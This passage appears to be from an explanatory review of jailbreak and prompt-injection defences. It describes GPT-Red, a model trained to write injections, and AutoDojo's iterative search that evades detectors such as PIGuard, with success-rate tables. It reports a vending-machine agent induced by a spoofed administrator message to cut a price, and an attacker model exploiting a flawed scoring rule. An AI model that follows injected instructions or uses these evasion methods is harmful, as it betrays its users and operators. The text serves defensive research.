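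More recent systems automate more of the cycle. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak data and research and adds them to its reference collections. It uses a data set's popularity as a rough guide to its quality, so an attacker might be able to mislead it by promoting bad data, much as decoys can mislead a program that learns worm signatures. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard in commercial use through six updates. The system watches for new jailbreaks and new kinds of harmful request, and starts an update only after a threat has been confirmed.

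False alarms can limit which defences an operator can use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system for blocking jailbreaks was less practical because it needed 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Its developers attacked that system again to find weaknesses before others could exploit them, and found two classes of attack that it didn't handle well. They then built a replacement that they describe as more robust, less prone to false alarms and needing much less computation.

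### Training an attacker and a defender together

OpenAI has automated that search on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a language model trained to attack other models, mainly with prompt injections. A prompt injection is text meant to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those from its user or developer. The attacker can hide it in a web page, email or file that the system reads during a task.

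The attacker and several defenders train at the same time. In each round:

1. The training program picks a task, such as searching the web or writing code, and one of the defenders.
2. It chooses a place where a real attacker could plausibly insert text, such as one search result, and gives the attacking model a goal, such as obtaining private data.
3. The attacking model tries different texts on the defender, reads the responses and submits its final choice.
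4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacking model earns nothing for them.
5. The defender carries out the task with the attack in place. The attacking model earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the task.
6. The program adjusts both models to make the behaviour that earned rewards more likely.

The attacking model can still earn rewards by exploiting badly written rules. In one task, the defender had to avoid Unicode symbols. One attack was a request for an answer in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the answer as a violation. A defender trained on such cases could become worse at ordinary conversations in Chinese.

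Wallace and colleagues compared this method with training a defender against a fixed attacking model. The defender improved faster and ended up more robust when the attacker was training too. When they trained only the attacker, it became good at defeating the defender it practised on but did worse against others, and it was more likely to repeat one type of attack. They give no figures for this last comparison.

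A single defender caused a similar problem even when both sides trained, so Wallace and colleagues used a varied group of defenders. When the developers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine different defenders, attacks that defeated one often failed against another, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. In Go, by contrast, nine rounds of training produced attackers that all used some form of the ring attack.

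OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The table shows how the finished model did on attacks and tasks left out of that training:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task that were not in training | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
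| Attacks that people wrote for the same competition | Resisted all of them |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out programming tasks from training. These are demanding tests of whether protection carries over to new attacks, but GPT-Red generated most of the attacks, and GPT-5.6 had trained on other attacks from GPT-Red. The human attacks are more independent of the training, but people wrote them for earlier models, so the perfect score doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist people who studied it and adjusted their attacks.

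The figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own model. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks that take several messages, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden information.

### Attacking the detector again

Fixed tricks have become less effective against some of the best models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that static obfuscation worked in at most 0.2% of attempts on two such models, while attacks that adapted to the model's refusals worked far more often.

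*AutoDojo* shows how easily an attacker can adapt to a detector. Its program keeps a ranked list of prompt injections and the number of tasks on which each succeeded. A language model takes this list, generates possible reasons why some attempts failed and writes a new injection, and the program adds the result to the list. After six rounds, the program returns the most successful of the new injections. It doesn't require access to the parameters of the detector or the target model, or information about which defence is in use.

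The table shows attack success rates against an assistant built with the language model GPT-4o-mini. The fixed attack is a standard text for testing defences. PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI try to detect or remove malicious instructions, while DRIFT mainly restricts what the assistant can do.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
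| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

An attacker can repeat the search after an operator retrains the detector, though it might take more than six rounds. The experiments don't measure how often a repeated search would succeed, because they used the detectors as their developers released them. Success also depends on the target. The adapted attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time when the assistant used Gemini-2.5-Flash.

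The detectors failed most often when the user had left the choice of action to something the assistant would read, such as a to-do list. In these tasks, adapted attacks on the GPT-4o-mini assistant got past PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified exactly what to do. A malicious entry on a to-do list can look just like a genuine one, so a detector may have nothing unusual to find. PIGuard and ProtectAI also removed harmless text that the assistant needed, which reduced the number of tasks it completed by a quarter to a half, even with no attack.

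### Restricting what untrusted text can do

A system can limit the damage from a malicious instruction without recognising it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise some hotel reviews, and one of them contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. Before the assistant reads the reviews, the system can restrict it to reading web pages, which is all the task requires. The assistant then can't send the money, however the attacker words the review.

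Broadly, Progent and DRIFT limit the assistant to actions that fit the user's request. CaMeL and ROPE instead track where information came from. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay a friend, the system can require that the friend's account number come from the user. It would then reject an account number from an email, even if the email caused the language model to use it.

In the *AutoDojo* experiments, attacks succeeded no more than 11% of the time against Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, even on tasks that left the choice of action open. The attacks' success rate against DRIFT still more than doubled when they adapted to it, partly because DRIFT relies on a language model to judge whether an instruction conflicts with the user's request. An attacker can try to fool that model like any other detector. CaMeL and ROPE don't have this weakness if their rules are correct, because rewording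 an instruction doesn't change where it came from.

These restrictions also prevent some legitimate work. When there was no attack, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks that the assistant completed by 18 percentage points with GPT-4o-mini and 25 with Claude-Haiku-4.5. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced the share of completed tasks more than any other defence on four of the five language models.

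GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and took requests over the messaging service Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red persuaded the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, using false information that made the message seem to come from an administrator. A system that checked the sender's account before allowing a price change would have refused the request, whatever the message contained.

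Restrictions are harder to design when the task itself depends on untrusted text. If a user asks an assistant to pay a bill, the amount and the account number may appear only in the bill. A rule against using these details would prevent the payment, but allowing them lets anyone who can alter the bill redirect the money. The system could ask the user to confirm the details, though this is less convenient.

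Restricting a system's actions also does little against a jailbreak that seeks dangerous information, because the attacker is the user and the attack succeeds if the system answers.
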